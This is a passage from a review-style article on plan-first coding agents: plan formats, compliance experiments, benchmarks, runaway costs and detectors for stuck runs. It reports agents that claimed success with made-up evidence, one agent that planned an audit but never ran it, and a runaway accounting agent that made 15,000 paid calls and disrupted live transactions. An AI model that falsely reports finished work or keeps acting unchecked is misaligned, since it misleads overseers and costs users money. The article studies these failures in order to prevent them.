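Waypoint also made the developers more willing to let the agent work unattended, with an average rating of 3.88 out of 5 for the Waypoint plan and 3.38 for the ordinary one. Their scores on a three-question quiz about the code and their own plan did not differ significantly, although a quiz that short, with only 16 people, could easily miss a small improvement in understanding. Even so, the result is a warning about approval as a safeguard, because a better presentation can make people more willing to authorise an agent without a matching improvement in their understanding.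 Felder and colleagues reply that people need to judge a plan's scope, assumptions and evidence rather than understand the whole codebase.

The implementation results show why it is useful to compare the work with the plan. All 32 implementations passed every test of the required features, but so did 16 that agents produced without a plan, so these tests do not show whether planning improves the solve rate. One of the passing implementations left out the planned changes to the web and mobile interfaces. In another case, a developer using an ordinary plan mode asked the agent for a final audit of the work against every requirement. The agent added the audit to its plan but never did it.

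Waypoint's better record on such requests can't be credited to the plan format alone, because its instructions also told the agent to run the checks and record the results during implementation. Those instructions may account for much of the difference, since six of the seven requests that agents missed in the ordinary plan modes concerned tests, final checks or working in increments. The developers were new to Karakeep, and most had five years of experience or less. In their own codebases, they might notice different problems or feel less need to review.

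### When the plan turns out to be wrong

If a developer finds a mistake during implementation and has the agent fix only the code, the next agent may treat the unchanged specification as correct and put the mistake back. Huntley's loop worked from a contradictory specification for a month, and an outdated specification can mislead an agent in the same way.

Structured-prompt-driven development, which Zhang and Xia helped develop in Thoughtworks' internal IT department, has a rule against this: "fix the prompt first". The "prompt" is a specification with seven parts, covering the requirements, the main entities and their relationships, the general approach, where the change fits in the system, the implementation steps, the team's coding standards, and limits the code must never break. The team stores it with the code and reviews it the same way.

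Zhang and Xia demonstrate the rule on a program that bills customers for using language models. The first version allows a bill to have no model name, because older bills lacked one. The business then decides that all old bills should get a default model name. This changes how the program behaves, so the developer has the agent update the specification first and then change only the affected code. When tidying the code without changing its behaviour, the agent edits the code first and then copies the changes into the specification. In an emergency, the team updates the specification before the code if one already covers the faulty area. If none does, the agent fixes the code directly, and Zhang and Xia acknowledge that somebody must then deliberately document the fix.

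Other tools leave more of this to the developer. Böckeler distinguishes specifications that developers use for one task and discard, those they keep and update for as long as the feature exists, and those they edit instead of code. She found that most tools were vague about which kind they were meant to support. Spec Kit's *Spec Persistence Models* now explicitly leaves each team to decide what happens to its documents when requirements change. Kiro has a button that updates the task list after a change to the requirements or design, and can also mark tasks that someone has already completed elsewhere.

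Tessl, which Böckeler tried in private beta, went furthest by having people edit only the specification. It generated a code file from the specification and, in a comment at the top, marked the file as not to be edited. This keeps the code consistent with the specification, but Böckeler got different code when she generated it several times from the same specification, and she had to keep adding detail to make the results more repeatable. The approach reminded her of model-driven development, an older method in which programs generated code from formal diagrams or special-purpose languages. That method never caught on for business software, partly because it was too rigid. Böckeler worries that generating code from specifications with a language model could be just as inflexible and also unpredictable, since the model does not translate a specification the same way each time.

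Critics also compare specification-driven tools with waterfall development, in which a team finishes the requirements, then the design, then the code, and finds out late whether its early decisions were right. Böckeler doesn't use the word "waterfall", but she likewise argues that developers have kept control of their work best by taking small, iterative steps, and that a long specification written in advance works against that.

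The blog post *GitHub Spec Kit* defends planning first by arguing that waterfall specifications failed because people wouldn't maintain documents separate from the code, and that agents can now maintain them. This answers the complaint about stale documents but not the one about learning late, because an agent can keep a specification up to date without discovering that users dislike the feature.

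Zhang and Xia have a better answer, which is to plan less at a time by dividing large requirements into pieces that take one to five days. In their billing example, they approved the analysis while some technical details were still unclear, expecting to settle those once they had something concrete to examine. They consider their method a poor choice for exploratory work and for areas where nobody has worked out the business rules. Their evidence is a worked example and their own experience. They also admit that two developers can write different specifications from the same requirement, with no objective standard for choosing the better one.

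How closely planning resembles waterfall depends largely on the size of the plan. A developer who uses Kiro's plan mode for the tasks Kiro recommends should discover a wrong assumption within about an hour of coding, whereas a team that specifies a whole product in advance could work for months before finding it.

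## Does planning first make agents solve more tasks?

Planning first often raises an agent's solve rate, but the gain ranges from large to almost none, and some plans lower the rate. Results vary partly because researchers test two different things and call both planning. A generic workflow is a list of steps that would suit almost any bug: find the code, reproduce the fault, fix it, test the fix. A task-specific plan names the files to change, the changes to make and the behaviour to preserve in one particular job, as the plan for the CSV export did.

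The largest controlled experiment tests a generic workflow, but developers who recommend planning usually mean a task-specific plan that someone has researched and perhaps reviewed.

### A generic workflow, with steps removed and added

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Plan Compliance in Autonomous Programming Agents*, analysed 21,120 trajectories to see whether agents follow such a workflow and whether it helps them. The study is also known by an earlier title, *From Plan to Action*. It uses SWE-agent, an open-source harness whose standing instructions to the model already include a plan with four phases:

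1. Navigation: the agent searches and reads the code to find the fault.
2. Reproduction: it writes a new test that fails because of the bug.
3. Patch: it edits the code.
4. Validation: it runs the reproduction test again and writes further tests of the fix.

Nothing in SWE-agent enforces these phases, so the model can skip or reorder them. Four models, all well behind the current ones, attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified under eight settings. One setting used the standard plan. Another removed it, leaving the agent with the bug report and an instruction to change the code accordingly. The other six altered the plan in some way or repeated it. Compared with the standard plan, the solve rates changed as follows in six of the other seven settings:

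| Setting | GPT-5 mini | Devstral-small | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | Small drop | Small drop | Substantial drop | Largest drop |
| No reproduction phase | Marked drop | Marked drop | Drop | Larger drop |
| No validation phase | Large drop | Smaller drop than without reproduction | Slight drop | Very large drop |
| Existing tests run at the start and end | Minimal drop | Minimal drop | Clear drop | Very large drop |
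| Summary of changes added at the end | Little change | Little change | Little change | Large drop |
| Standard plan repeated every five turns | Gain | Gain | Gain | Gain |

In the remaining setting, the agent had to write the patch before the reproduction test. DeepSeek-V3 solved 191 of the 500 tasks (38.2%) with the standard plan and 196 (39.2%) with the patch-first order. That difference means little, because the same agent gets different results when it runs the same tasks twice. Liu and colleagues therefore ran the standard plan three times and compared the two orders on the tasks whose result never changed. DeepSeek-V3 solved 38.3% of those tasks with the standard order and 38% with the patch-first order. The patch-first order moderately reduced the solve rates of GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, though Devstral-small mostly ignored it and reproduced the bug first.

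The standard plan helped all four models, and most of the tasks that agents solved only with the plan were of medium difficulty. The size of the benefit seems to depend on what a model does without a plan. The two DeepSeek models tended to find the code, edit it and stop, often without testing anything. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small followed much of the standard workflow unprompted, so they had less to gain from the plan.

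Models learn these habits in training. nilenso's *Trajectory shapes* (2026) describes trajectories as traces of learned workflows. It reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took an average of 77.5 steps on SWE-Bench Pro tasks while GPT-5 took 59.5, although both ran in SWE-agent. If a model has already learned to investigate, fix and test, telling it to do so adds little.

### How closely the agents followed the plan

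Liu and colleagues score each trajectory in three ways, always counting a phase from its first appearance:

- Phase compliance is the share of the planned phases that appear at all.
- Order compliance is the length of the longest sequence of phases in the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases. The sequence may skip over phases that are out of place.
- Phase fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by that number plus any other kinds of activity the agent added.

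The overall score is the cube root of phase compliance × order compliance × fidelity. In one trajectory, the agent wrote a reproduction script in turns 1 to 4, read the code in turns 5 to 7, first tried to edit it in turn 8 and began validation in turn 10. All four phases appear, so phase compliance is 1. Navigation came late but the other three phases are in the right order, so order compliance is 3/4. The agent added nothing else, so fidelity is 1. The overall score is (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3), or 0.91, even though the agent failed to fix the bug.

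Another agent also failed after reading the code for three turns, making one edit and submitting it. Its phase compliance and order compliance are both 0.5, which gives an overall score of 0.63. A skipped phase lowers two of the three components, so it reduces the score more than a phase in the wrong place does. The score does not reflect how well the agent carried out a phase, so a reproduction test that checks for the wrong behaviour counts as much as a good one.

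Successful runs of Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan more closely than their failed runs. For DeepSeek-V3, the difference was small enough to be chance. GPT-5 mini's failed runs followed the plan more closely than its successful ones, though that could also be chance. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, which would make compliance look higher in its failed runs. The comparison between settings is therefore better evidence than the link between compliance and success.

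That comparison suggests that a plan helps in ways other than giving the agent steps to follow. DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least, yet its solve rate fell the most when the plan was removed. Repeating the plan every five turns raised the solve rates of all four models, but only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan noticeably more closely. Liu and colleagues think the reminders keep an agent from drifting into side issues, such as exploring unrelated folders, as its context fills with file contents and error messages.

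They also tried the settings on 31 Python tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, where compliance was 13% lower on average. They kept only tasks that at least one model had solved with the standard plan. This selection favours the standard plan, because some of those successes were probably lucky and would be hard to repeat under any setting.

### When a plan does harm

One of the study's main conclusions is that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. The clearest evidence comes from plans that left out only the reproduction phase. With these plans, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small wrote reproduction tests less consistently than with no plan, and their solve rates fell further. Agents apparently treat a step missing from the plan as unnecessary, even if they would have taken it without a plan.

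The results for the DeepSeek models support the conclusion less well. In 349 of its 500 runs without the reproduction phase, DeepSeek-R1 wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, which the harness could not execute, and the repeated errors ended many of these runs. The same fault occurred in 413 runs when the plan merely asked for a summary at the end. Asking for a summary is unlikely to mislead an agent about where a bug is, so DeepSeek-R1 seems to have failed because it could not use the tool format reliably. DeepSeek-V3 did better with an incomplete plan than with none. It solved slightly fewer tasks without the validation phase and substantially fewer without any plan.

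Extra steps can also do harm when a model does not usually take them. DeepSeek-V3 did worse when the plan required it to run the project's existing tests, a sensible step that GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often took without being asked. The tests produced long output at the start of the run, which seems to have led the agent into fixing the test environment instead of looking for the bug.

Agents also fixed some bugs only when they had no plan: 34 for GPT-5 mini, 28 for Devstral-small, 23 for DeepSeek-V3 and 11 for DeepSeek-R1. Of these, 4, 16, 4 and 7 remained after allowing for variation between runs. Liu and colleagues read through them and found a common pattern in which the agent, when given the standard plan, wrote a wrong reproduction test and then spent the run trying to satisfy it.

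Suppose a plan leads an agent to write a test that expects an error for a blank date, when the function should return an empty result. A correct fix fails this test, so the agent discards it and tries something else. More attempts won't help as long as the agent trusts the test. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote the correct fix straight away.

Chance may still account for many of these cases. Agents whose plan lacked the validation phase also fixed bugs that they had consistently failed to fix with the standard plan: 7 for GPT-5 mini, 19 for Devstral-small, 5 for DeepSeek-V3 and 1 for DeepSeek-R1. Those agents validated their fixes anyway, so the change to the plan can't explain the successes. Judging by this comparison, only DeepSeek-R1 fixed clearly more such bugs without a plan than chance would explain. The models may also have remembered some fixes from their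 training data, and the instruction to reproduce the bug first may have got in the way. If so, skipping the plan would not have this advantage on new bugs.

### Scoring the plan itself

*RigorBench* (Madiraju and Madiraju, 2026) is a benchmark of 100 tasks designed to measure how agents work as well as what they produce. The tasks include features that span several files, bugs with deceptively obvious solutions and requests that are impossible or ambiguous. Madiraju and Madiraju ran Gemini 3.5 Flash in four harnesses. The baseline was a plain agent loop. Agent-Skills adds specialised tools, and Superpowers adds context and prompt management. Agent-Rigor, which they developed, takes the agent through six phases and makes it write a plan file before it changes any code.

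The process score is a weighted average of seven components, each between 0 and 1. They cover planning, testing, recovery from errors, abstention (recognising that a task is impossible or needs clarification), keeping the code working between steps, the thoroughness of test checks, and efficiency in reading files. A separate outcome score measures whether the finished software works.

| Harness | Planning score | Process score | Outcome score |
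|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Agent-Skills | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Superpowers | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Agent-Rigor | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Agent-Rigor leads in the process score mostly because plans earn points. Thirty percent of the planning score depends on whether the agent produces an explicit plan before coding, with full credit for a separate document and partial credit for planning within its reasoning. The rest depends on how well the plan divides up the work, which another model judges, and on whether the agent carries out the steps in order. A harness that requires a plan file gets many of these points automatically.

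Planning has a weight of 0.15 in the process score, so the rise in the planning score from 0.22 to 0.82 adds 0.09. That is about 70% of the 0.13 gap between Agent-Rigor and the baseline. Madiraju and Madiraju acknowledge that the improvement is "partly by construction" and disclose their conflict of interest.

The outcome score does not reward plans, so its rise from 0.64 to 0.83 is more interesting. But Agent-Rigor changes the whole routine, and the experiment did not test a version with only the plan removed. The other two harnesses raised the outcome score by 0.06 and 0.08 with almost no improvement in the process score, so some features of a harness evidently help without more planning. Within a single harness, process and outcome scores were barely correlated (0.12 for Agent-Rigor and 0.05 for the baseline, neither statistically significant).

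Planning made no visible difference to abstention, which scored 0.56 in the baseline and 0.57 in Agent-Rigor. The scoring leaves little room for a difference, because only 20 of the 100 tasks test abstention. The other 80 receive a default score of 0.50, so even a perfect agent would average 0.60. On the 20 relevant tasks, the harnesses scored between 0.75 and 0.85. Making an agent write a plan evidently doesn't make it ask about unclear requests. On a separate measure of this, Agent-Rigor scored 0.20, the same as the baseline, and Agent-Skills scored 0.40.

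Agent-Rigor also used fewer tokens, about 37,400 per task against 42,500 for the baseline. Madiraju and Madiraju attribute the 12% saving to fewer failed repairs, which saved more tokens than writing the plans used. The saving is an average, and on some tasks planning was a waste. When asked to build a standard login feature, the baseline quickly wrote a familiar solution and scored 0.82, while Agent-Rigor scored 0.53. More elaborate plans don't necessarily save money either, since implementation cost more with Waypoint.

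### What a task-specific plan adds

Developers mainly expect a researched plan to provide information about the code. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenRefine, an open-source program for cleaning up data. When a user imports a tab-separated file, the program strips spaces from the start and end of each field, even if the user has turned trimming off. The reference plan identifies the branch of `SeparatorBasedImporter.parseOneFile` that handles these files and has the agent switch off two default settings in the parsing library. An accompanying requirements note adds that CSV import must not change, which the bug report doesn't mention.

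SWE-RPG contains 163 tasks with reference plans of this kind. Each step states its goal, the relevant files, the intended changes and the constraints to respect. The plans average about two steps and almost 12 constraints each. To check a plan, the researchers had a coding agent follow it one step at a time, while a model judged whether the result was equivalent to the corresponding part of the developers' fix. If it was not, another agent revised the step.

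A detailed and correct plan can therefore be enough for an agent to write the right code. However, the agent that wrote these plans could see the finished fix, while someone planning a new change has to discover the same facts without it.

The benchmark also gives an upper limit on how many failures better research and planning could directly prevent. Three coding agents, each paired with six recent models that included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, solved 31.5% of the tasks on average. In 46.7% of all runs, or about two-thirds of the failed ones, the main cause of failure was a missed requirement or a fault in the implementation plan. Missed implicit requirements were the largest problem. Some of these runs might fail even with better planning, since an agent with a correct plan can still make a mistake in the code. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), which compares 19 agents on the same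 tasks, found that agents that gather context before they edit succeed more often, though this is a correlation.

### Giving an agent somebody else's plan

A more direct test is to give an agent a plan for a particular task and see whether the agent does better. Hayashi, Pang and colleagues did this in *Self-Abstraction from Grounded Experience for Plan-Guided Policy Refinement* (2025) with SAGE, a method developed by Salesforce researchers. An agent first attempts the task. SAGE then condenses the attempt into a short plan with the key steps, dependencies and constraints, and the agent starts again with that plan in its context.

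With GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, SAGE raised an ordinary agent's solve rate by a relative 7.2%. If the ordinary agent solved 70% of its tasks, the gain would be about five percentage points. A second run without new information would on average do no better than the first, so the plan seems to carry useful information from one run to the next. But the method costs more than an ordinary run because the agent has to attempt the task twice.

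The group that studied plan compliance later tested SAGE with a plan from a stronger model, using the Python tasks of SWE-Bench Pro (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026, *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*). The stronger model read the agent's first trajectory, without being told whether it had succeeded, and wrote a new plan for a second run. GPT-5.2-Codex planned for DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and MiniMax-M3 for MiniMax-M2.5.

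| Model carrying out the task | Solve rate with SWE-agent's own plan | Solve rate with the supplied plan | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 18.8% | $0.05 → $0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 18.2% | $0.78 → $1.16 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 50.4% | $0.24 → $0.34 |

With a plan from a stronger model, one model solved more tasks and two solved fewer. Of the 266 Python tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, DeepSeek-V3 solved about eight fewer and MiniMax-M2.5 about six fewer, which could easily be chance. The plans did not reliably improve results, and using them always cost more.

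In one failure, Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed a bug in Ansible, a tool for automating computer set-up, on its first run, but the planner then told it to put the change in a file that did not exist. The agent spent the first ten steps of its second run looking for the file and ended without writing a fix. A generic workflow can't cause this mistake because it names no files. A task-specific plan is useful because it is detailed, but those details can be wrong about the code, and an agent told to follow the plan may not question them. A developer who knew the repository would probably have caught the error in review, but neither SAGE experiment had a developer review the plans.

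Advice about only the next step worked better. LivePlan, a system built by Liu and colleagues, uses fixed rules to spot signs of trouble in a run, then adds either a standard message or a suggestion from the stronger model to the agent's context. LivePlan raised solve rates on the same tasks by 12.3 points for DeepSeek-V3, 15.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.5 for MiniMax-M2.5.

Short advice leaves less room for error than a complete plan, and the stronger model gives it after seeing what the agent has just done. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the advice's length, because LivePlan also blocks some actions, such as submitting a fix without testing it, and keeps SWE-agent's generic workflow, which SAGE replaced.

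These experiments also didn't test giving the whole task to the stronger model. If GPT-5.2-Codex could have fixed the bugs by itself, the help it gave a weaker model is better evidence about the cheapest way to divide the work than about the value of planning.

### Whether stronger models gain less

In the compliance study, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, a small model specialised in coding, both performed only slightly worse without the standard plan. Both tended to follow most of the workflow anyway, so training a model to follow such a workflow may matter more than its general ability in reducing the guidance it needs.

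LivePlan's results look at first like clearer support, because MiniMax-M2.5 started with the highest solve rate and gained the fewest points. But a model that already solves most of the tasks has fewer left to gain. The picture changes if one divides each gain by the share of tasks that the agent failed without LivePlan:

| Model carrying out the task | SWE-Bench Pro, Python: gain in points | As a share of earlier failures | SWE-bench Verified: gain in points | As a share of earlier failures |
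|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.3 | 16% | 11.2 | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.2 | 18% | 10.6 | 17% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 5.5 | 11% | 5.0 | 19% |

By this measure, MiniMax-M2.5 gained about as much as the others on SWE-bench Verified but less on SWE-Bench Pro. It had a different adviser, so the difference may reflect the quality of the advice. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and next-step advice differs from a plan.

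The Waypoint experiment tested reviewed plans with more recent models, but its two features were too easy to reveal a benefit in the solve rate. Passing tests also doesn't show whether a plan-first prompt produces code that is easier to maintain. SWE-RPG's low solve rates suggest that planning would help more on harder tasks with unstated requirements, provided that the person or model writing the plan can find those requirements before the code is written.

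## Why do attempts run away, and how can a stuck run be recognised?

With or without a plan, an agent can keep working long after it has lost any realistic chance of finishing its task. Such a runaway attempt keeps using turns and money, or keeps changing things outside the program, without getting closer to a correct result. This happens easily because the harness calls the model again after an error and the model proposes something else to try, but nothing in the agent loop checks whether the last twenty turns achieved anything.

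Even on a benchmark, agents can use a noticeable share of their computation on tasks they can't solve. *Beyond Resolution Rates* examined 9,374 SWE-bench Verified trajectories from 19 agents and found that 12.4% of the computation went on 55 tasks that none of them solved.

### How the cost of a run grows

The harness resends the whole record at every turn, so the developer pays for the same text many times. Suppose each turn adds *d* tokens to the record. The model reads *d* tokens on the first turn, 2*d* on the second and *nd* on turn *n*, which makes a total of

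*d*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *d* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

Doubling the number of turns therefore roughly quadruples the number of tokens. If each turn adds 1,500 tokens and the model costs $3 per million input tokens, 50 turns cost about $5.70 and 100 turns cost about $22.70. The hundredth turn costs 45 cents, a hundred times as much as the first.

Prefix caching lowers the price of the repeated text. The provider stores the results of processing one request, and if the next request begins with exactly the same text, it reuses them and charges less, typically a tenth of the normal price. In the example, only the *d* new tokens on each turn then cost the full price *p*, so the total becomes

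*p* · *d* · [*n* + 0.1 · *n*(*n* − 1)/2].

| Turns | Input tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with perfect caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 million | $1.46 | $0.25 |
| 50 | 1.9 million | $5.74 | $0.78 |
| 100 | 7.6 million | $22.73 | $2.68 |

These figures leave out the charge for the text the model writes. Caching makes the run much cheaper, but the cost of rereading still grows with the square of the number of turns. By turn 21, rereading has cost as much as the new text, and over 100 turns it makes up 83% of the bill.

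In *TurnCost*, Kumar (2026) estimated costs for 600 real trajectories by two open-weight models, each running in OpenHands and SWE-agent. The trajectories had no billing data, so Kumar simulated the cache turn by turn. The cache supplied 98.6% of the input tokens, and a calculation that ignored it overstated the cost by a factor of about 7.1 on average. That factor fell to 4.0 with a cache that worked 90% as well, and to 1.45 at 50%. Real caches are imperfect because providers delete stored text after a while and may send the next request to a different machine. If an agent waits too long for a test suite to finish, its entire history could be billed at full price.

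In Kumar's sample, cost grew in proportion to the number of turns raised to the power 1.23, so twice as many turns cost about 2.3 times as much. Cost grew more slowly than in the example, partly because the charge for newly written text doesn't build up from turn to turn, and partly because the longer runs had shorter tool outputs. The number of turns explained 84% of the variation in cost (on a logarithmic scale), while the average size of a tool output explained 4%. Part of the link between turns and cost is automatic, since a run's cost is the sum of the costs of its turns. Still, the result suggests that reading huge build logs isn't the main reason runs get expensive. The median tool output was between 118 and 286 tokens, depending on the model and harness, and even aggressive trimming saved only 11% to 19%.

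Moving a long run to a cheaper model can also raise the cost, because the new model has no cached copy of the history. If the first model costs $3 per million tokens and 30 cents per million cached tokens, a model with a list price of 60 cents is 80% cheaper by list price, but processing the history with it costs twice as much.

Kumar's sample contains no runs that hit their turn limit, because these were removed when the data was assembled. That excludes runs such as an agent rereading a large log until its budget runs out, so the figures describe ordinary long runs better than runaway ones.

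The cost per turn can't grow forever, because the record eventually fills the context window and the harness has to shorten it. A turn therefore costs at most as much as processing one full window. The total cost then depends on how many turns the agent takes and how quickly it takes them.

### Two expensive runs

*AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security company Mandiant, describes a financial-services firm that had an agent reconcile anomalies in its accounts. According to Churchill's (2026) retelling, *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, the agent reached a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent repeatedly tried to correct the record, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and running up about $50,000 in charges. It could also write directly to the billing databases, and it disrupted live transactions.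 Pogorelec (2026), in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, reported the same sum in the trade press.

This was an accounting agent, but a coding agent can also mistakenly treat every failure as a reason to try again. Rereading a long history can't by itself explain the bill, because the agent made more than four calls a second at over $3 each, and $3 would buy a million input tokens at the price used above. The agent probably made many calls at the same time, and may have used a much more expensive model or triggered other paid services. Churchill does not say what the calls were, but points out that a spending alert would have been little use, because a run this fast can be over before anyone reads the alert.

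The other case is smaller, and the journalist who described it in Semafor also paid for it. The journalist had asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to revive an ambitious project after a glitch erased the earlier chats. The agent got stuck in a loop, reviewing the same data over and over. It was running on a home computer that the journalist reached remotely, and a poor connection abroad meant that nobody was checking on it. The bill came to just under $500. The explanation Codex later gave was that the agent had taken its prompt "too literally", although Codex had written the prompt. That is a model's guess after the event and weak evidence about the cause.

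Ordinary faults can cause runs this large. In *Codex Credits Dissappearing*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, an apparent member of OpenAI's staff wrote that a single run can consume tens of millions of tokens if the agent keeps retrying or a cloud job gets stuck. In the example above, the agent would read about 30 million tokens over 200 turns, if the context window were large enough. One job in the thread used most of a customer's weekly allowance, and at the time customers could not see which job was responsible.

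### Are long runs failing runs?

A harness could recognise failing runs by counting turns if they were reliably longer than successful ones. Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, found some support for this. They compared successful and failed runs by three agents, OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus, on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite. Failed runs were longer on average in all six comparisons, by 12.6% to 82.5%, and their lengths varied more. The researchers measured length in steps, counting each thought, action and result separately, so a single turn can add three steps.

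Even so, their data don't show a safe step limit for stopping a run. On SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent's failed runs averaged 180 steps and its successful runs 152, but its longest successful run took 447 steps, while its longest failed run took 377.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* repeats the comparison with 19 agents. For every agent, failed runs are again longer than successful ones, by 14.0% to 111.9%. The pattern reverses when the study compares different agents on the same task. Across the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6.

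Both results can be true because tasks differ in difficulty. For example, an agent might always take 20 turns on an easy task and 60 on a hard one, whether or not it succeeds. If it solves 90 of 100 easy tasks and 30 of 100 hard ones, its successes average 30 turns and its failures 55, because most of the failures are on hard tasks. The failures are 83% longer on average, even though the length of a run on any given task doesn't help predict whether it will succeed.

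Comparing agents on the same task removes this problem, but the successful runs then come disproportionately from stronger agents, which may also read and test more before they submit. The reversal therefore doesn't show that an agent would do better if it kept going longer.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* has only one run of each agent on each task, so it can't show whether an agent becomes more likely to fail a given task the longer it runs. Srinivasan and colleagues had repeated runs, but found nothing in the first 20,000 tokens that reliably separated the attempts that would fail. Run length is still useful for budgeting, because a run that has gone on much longer than usual is probably on a hard task, and agents fail hard tasks more often. But an agent can take many turns on a hard task without being stuck.

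The content of a run is more informative than its length. On one task in Django, a Python web framework, Claude Sonnet 4 took 37 actions and GPT-4 took 36, both in SWE-agent. Claude Sonnet 4 read the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit, tested it several times and solved the task. GPT-4 found the right file but edited it repeatedly, introduced 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed.

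Among the 19 agents, those that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68), as did those that spent more of their steps on testing (0.50). Agents that spent more of their first ten steps on edits solved fewer (−0.78). *Beyond Resolution Rates* suggests that a monitor could use early editing to flag runs that are likely to fail.

That suggestion goes further than the evidence. The same study found that agents hardly change these habits from task to task. Claude 3 Opus began editing immediately on every task, easy or hard, while OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 typically waited until the ninth or tenth step. A monitor that looked for early edits would therefore flag nearly every Claude 3 Opus run and almost no OpenHands runs. The habits could help a developer choose between agents, but they don't show which of one agent's runs has gone wrong. Even between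 agents there are exceptions. An agent that combined the Trae harness with a Doubao model solved 78% of the tasks with almost no testing.

### How a run gets stuck

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the moment when a run goes wrong. They collected 1,794 runs on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line jobs, using three harnesses and seven models, and 1,184 of the runs failed. Most of the models date from 2025, and newer ones have since overtaken them. For each failure, a model drafted notes on what had happened, then two people checked them against the full record and settled the labels.

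On turn 7 of the median failed run, the agent made the error that led to its failure. By about turn 12 the run had reached "lock-in", after which the agent never returned to a correct path. The first visible sign of trouble came around turn 16. The median failed run lasted 27 turns, so the agent spent much of it building on a mistake.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing repository. On turn 2 it tried to move into the repository's folder, but the command failed without printing anything. The agent saw no error, assumed the command had worked, and wrote every page in the wrong place. Nothing looked wrong until turn 23, when it tried to save its work with Git and Git reported that it was not in a repository. Printing the name of the current folder on turn 3 would have exposed the mistake.

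This was a false premise, the most common type of decisive error, which accounted for 30.7% of the failures. In a further 14.9%, the agent ignored or forgot a stated requirement. In both types, and in smaller groups such as misread output, the agent already had the information it needed. Together, these errors accounted for 57.9% of the failures. Missing knowledge or skill accounted for 32.8%, and obstacles in the environment for most of the rest. A research step that includes listing unchecked assumptions could plausibly prevent some of the false premises, though Zhao and colleagues did not test that.

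Few agents stopped once a run had locked in. Zhao and colleagues sorted the failed runs by what the agent mostly did from that point on:

| What the agent mostly did after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted turns | Median turns left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up soon afterwards | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
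| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents wasted the most turns when they knew that something was wrong but had misjudged the cause. *Beyond Resolution Rates* gives an example from Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. A figure's resolution doubled every time a program saved and reloaded it on certain high-resolution screens. The best agent understood the doubling but edited four files that deal with displays, when the correct fix was three lines in the code that saves the figure. Each edit in a run like this can look reasonable, and the agent has no obvious reason to stop.

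Made-up evidence was more common than the table suggests, because it also occurred in runs where the agent mostly did something else. It appeared in 26% of failed runs, and in 84% of those cases it began at or after lock-in. A completion signal late in a troubled run therefore needs an independent check.

In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. The median recovery took 5 turns, while the median failed attempt at recovery took 12. Visible error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones, but the agent responded to at least one signal while recovery was still possible in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones.

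Part of that gap may arise because Zhao and colleagues count only responses made before lock-in. In a typical failed run, the first visible sign came after lock-in, so many of those agents may have had nothing to respond to in time. Lock-in is also identified in hindsight, from the fact that the agent did not recover, so it doesn't show that recovery was impossible.

### What a detector should watch

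A detector that stopped a run at its first error would have ended 71% of the successful runs in that study. A more useful detector would count the turns since an error appeared and check whether the agent has dealt with it. Half of the successful recoveries took more than five turns, so a cut-off of five is too low, but an agent that has spent ten or twelve turns on one error has good reason to question its diagnosis. The harness could tell it to list its assumptions and check each one before editing anything else.

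The detector also has to distinguish a repeated action from a lack of progress. Suppose the agent building the expense export has run its three tests eight times and edited the code before each run. Rerunning tests after an edit is good practice, but if the same test has failed with the same message all eight times, the edits are not working. The detector should therefore compare test results. If it compared only commands, it would also flag healthy runs, and if it looked for identical edits, it would miss this stuck one.

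Checking for repetition can miss many stuck runs. In Zhao and colleagues' study, agents that mainly repeated one approach accounted for 29% of the wasted turns, while those that repaired the wrong problem accounted for 39%, and their edits may all be different. Detecting the second group requires a measure of progress that the agent doesn't control, such as the number of failing tests in a suite it cannot edit. The agent's own tests are not enough. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, the best agents' fixes for 12 small but unsolved bugs passed the tests the agents had written, but most of the fixes treated a symptom instead of the cause.

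An agent ignoring an error is another warning sign, and the harness can make errors harder to ignore. Kumar found 518 cases in which a harness had truncated a long tool output. When the harness added advice, such as to search for something narrower, the agent narrowed its request on the next turn 76.9% of the time, compared with 44.0% when the harness only marked the cut. The two groups may differ in other ways, but a line of advice is easy to add.

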